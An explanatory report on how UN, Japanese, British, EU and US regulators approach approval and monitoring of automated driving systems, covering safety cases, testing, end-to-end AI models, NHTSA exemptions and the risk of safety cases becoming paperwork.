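- **Safety management system.** The manufacturer needs an organised process for finding and reducing risks, from development through to operation, and auditors check it.
- **Safety case.** The manufacturer submits claims, arguments and evidence that the system can do the whole driving task safely.
- **Testing.** The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and real roads, and the manufacturer has to show that its test environments, including simulators, are credible.
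- **In-service monitoring.** The manufacturer watches how the vehicles perform and reports significant safety events to the authorities.

An automated driving system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposed explanation of this requirement. Under the proposal, the manufacturer would explain how it determines and applies that level of safety, and no single approach is presumed better. A developer could therefore compare crash rates, model how an attentive driver would respond in each scenario, or do both.

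In a session report included in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026), Japan's representative explained that the texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on tests with fixed pass marks. This suits software that changes, because the rules need not predict every design, but it makes approval depend heavily on the assessor's judgement. A report from a later meeting, in May 2026, shows how detailed the threat model may need to be. An annex lists animal behaviours as specifically as those of pedestrians and cyclists, and experts discussed whether animals should count as road users.

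The framework gives a bounded learner a possible route to approval. A manufacturer could include the whole range of the walking-speed cap in the safety case and then monitor how the cars use it. The second phase of work covers how large an update must be before it needs a new approval. The first version also left out remote assistance, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), so it did not settle how to assess a person in Michigan who gives a car in Austin a wrong answer. In October 2026 Britain proposed agreeing on definitions for remote support and then considering new requirements.

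In other October proposals, Britain pointed out that some of the text's requirements have no matching assessment method, and some assessment methods have no matching requirement. The European Commission suggested an emergency recovery plan for fleet-wide failures, and a formal link from monitoring results to corrective action and a review of the approval, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Both of the Commission's ideas would be relevant to a fault like Waymo's, which one release spread to every car.

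### Japan's proposal on end-to-end systems

In early October 2026 Japan submitted a paper on how to regulate end-to-end systems, which use a single AI model for the whole driving task. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, Japan acknowledges benefits including flexible responses to traffic and less dependence on detailed maps, which lowers the cost of deployment. It is concerned that engineers can see little of how the model reaches a decision, may struggle to reproduce its behaviour, and may be unable to find the root cause of an accident.

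Japan's paper proposes identifying the issues, discussing them and any requirements specific to end-to-end systems, and then amending the rules. It doesn't yet propose any such requirements.

An end-to-end system would make the example safety case harder to write. The shield receives a walking speed that engineers can name, limit and compare with measurements, whereas a single network might have only internal values with no agreed meaning. A developer could still put an independent monitor and shield around the network, and the safety case would then depend on them. If the developer relied on the network alone, the evidence would have to come almost entirely from testing its behaviour, the method most affected by the problem of rare events.

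### Guidance in the United States

No federal safety standard for automated driving is in force in the United States. The main guidance dates from 2017, and NHTSA's *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment* describes a plan to replace it chapter by chapter. The proposed chapters cover topics including the safety case, safety management and testing methods.

On 25 June 2026, one day after the UN vote, NHTSA withdrew a January 2025 proposal for a voluntary national programme to evaluate vehicles with automated driving systems, according to Venable's *The On-Ramp* (2026). The agency has started work on binding performance requirements instead. US law requires these to be practicable and stated in objective terms, with objective test procedures. A safety case is hard to reconcile with this because competent assessors may disagree about whether its argument is convincing.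 The United States may therefore find the UN framework's tests easier to adopt than its safety case.

A research consortium will spend three years and $5 million developing performance standards to inform a national rule. Advocates for Highway & Auto Safety, a campaign group, objected that this work should not replace binding federal requirements, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update*. The update also describes a bill on automated trucks that would require the manufacturer to prepare a safety case.

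The closest US parallel to approving a system that changes is a new kind of exemption for vehicles that do not meet all existing design standards. NHTSA used to set one list of conditions for a vehicle's whole life, but concluded that fixed terms cannot account for systems that keep developing. It now pairs a basic exemption with an operating authorisation that it can modify, for example to let the vehicles do more. Zoox received such an exemption in July 2026, for up to 2,500 robotaxis a year over two years. Under this arrangement, NHTSA oversees operations but does not approve each new model.

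US monitoring after deployment is more established. Companies must report certain crashes, and NHTSA received reports of 517 crashes involving automated driving systems between June and December 2025. By July 2026, the agency's follow-up with companies had contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls, counts that also cover driver-assistance systems. Crash reports can reveal problems on the road, but they cannot show how close a learner came to its limits on trips that ended safely.

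### When a safety case becomes paperwork

The manufacturer usually writes the safety case, chooses the evidence and wants the approval, so it can easily collect documents that support a claim and stop looking for reasons the claim might be false.

A Nimrod patrol aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers. The people who prepared it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and the work had become a paperwork exercise. Relying on an autonomous vehicle's mileage instead of a safety argument is a similar mistake.

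Defenders of safety cases reply that a fixed test can also become a formality. A car may pass every scene in an official test and fail in one that the test left out, and a manufacturer that knows the scenes in advance can tune its software to them. They argue that a safety case at least lets others criticize its assumptions. They would improve safety cases by requiring each one to state what would prove its claims false, and by giving an independent reviewer the power to demand further tests or refuse approval.

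For the example car, the developer could commit in advance to a claim that fewer than 1 pedestrian in 1,000 moves faster than the current cap. If five people exceed it in the next 1,000 crossings, the claim is probably false, because a true rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce five or more such cases less than 0.4% of the time. The car then returns to its most cautious cap while engineers investigate.

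This reply is convincing only if someone outside the company can see the measurements and act on them. The UN framework provides for audits and reporting, but Britain lists requirements without a method for assessing them, which shows how paperwork could still be accepted as evidence. The measurements also have to be independent of the learner. If the learner supplied the walking speeds and underestimated them, it could lower the cap and still record nobody walking faster than it.
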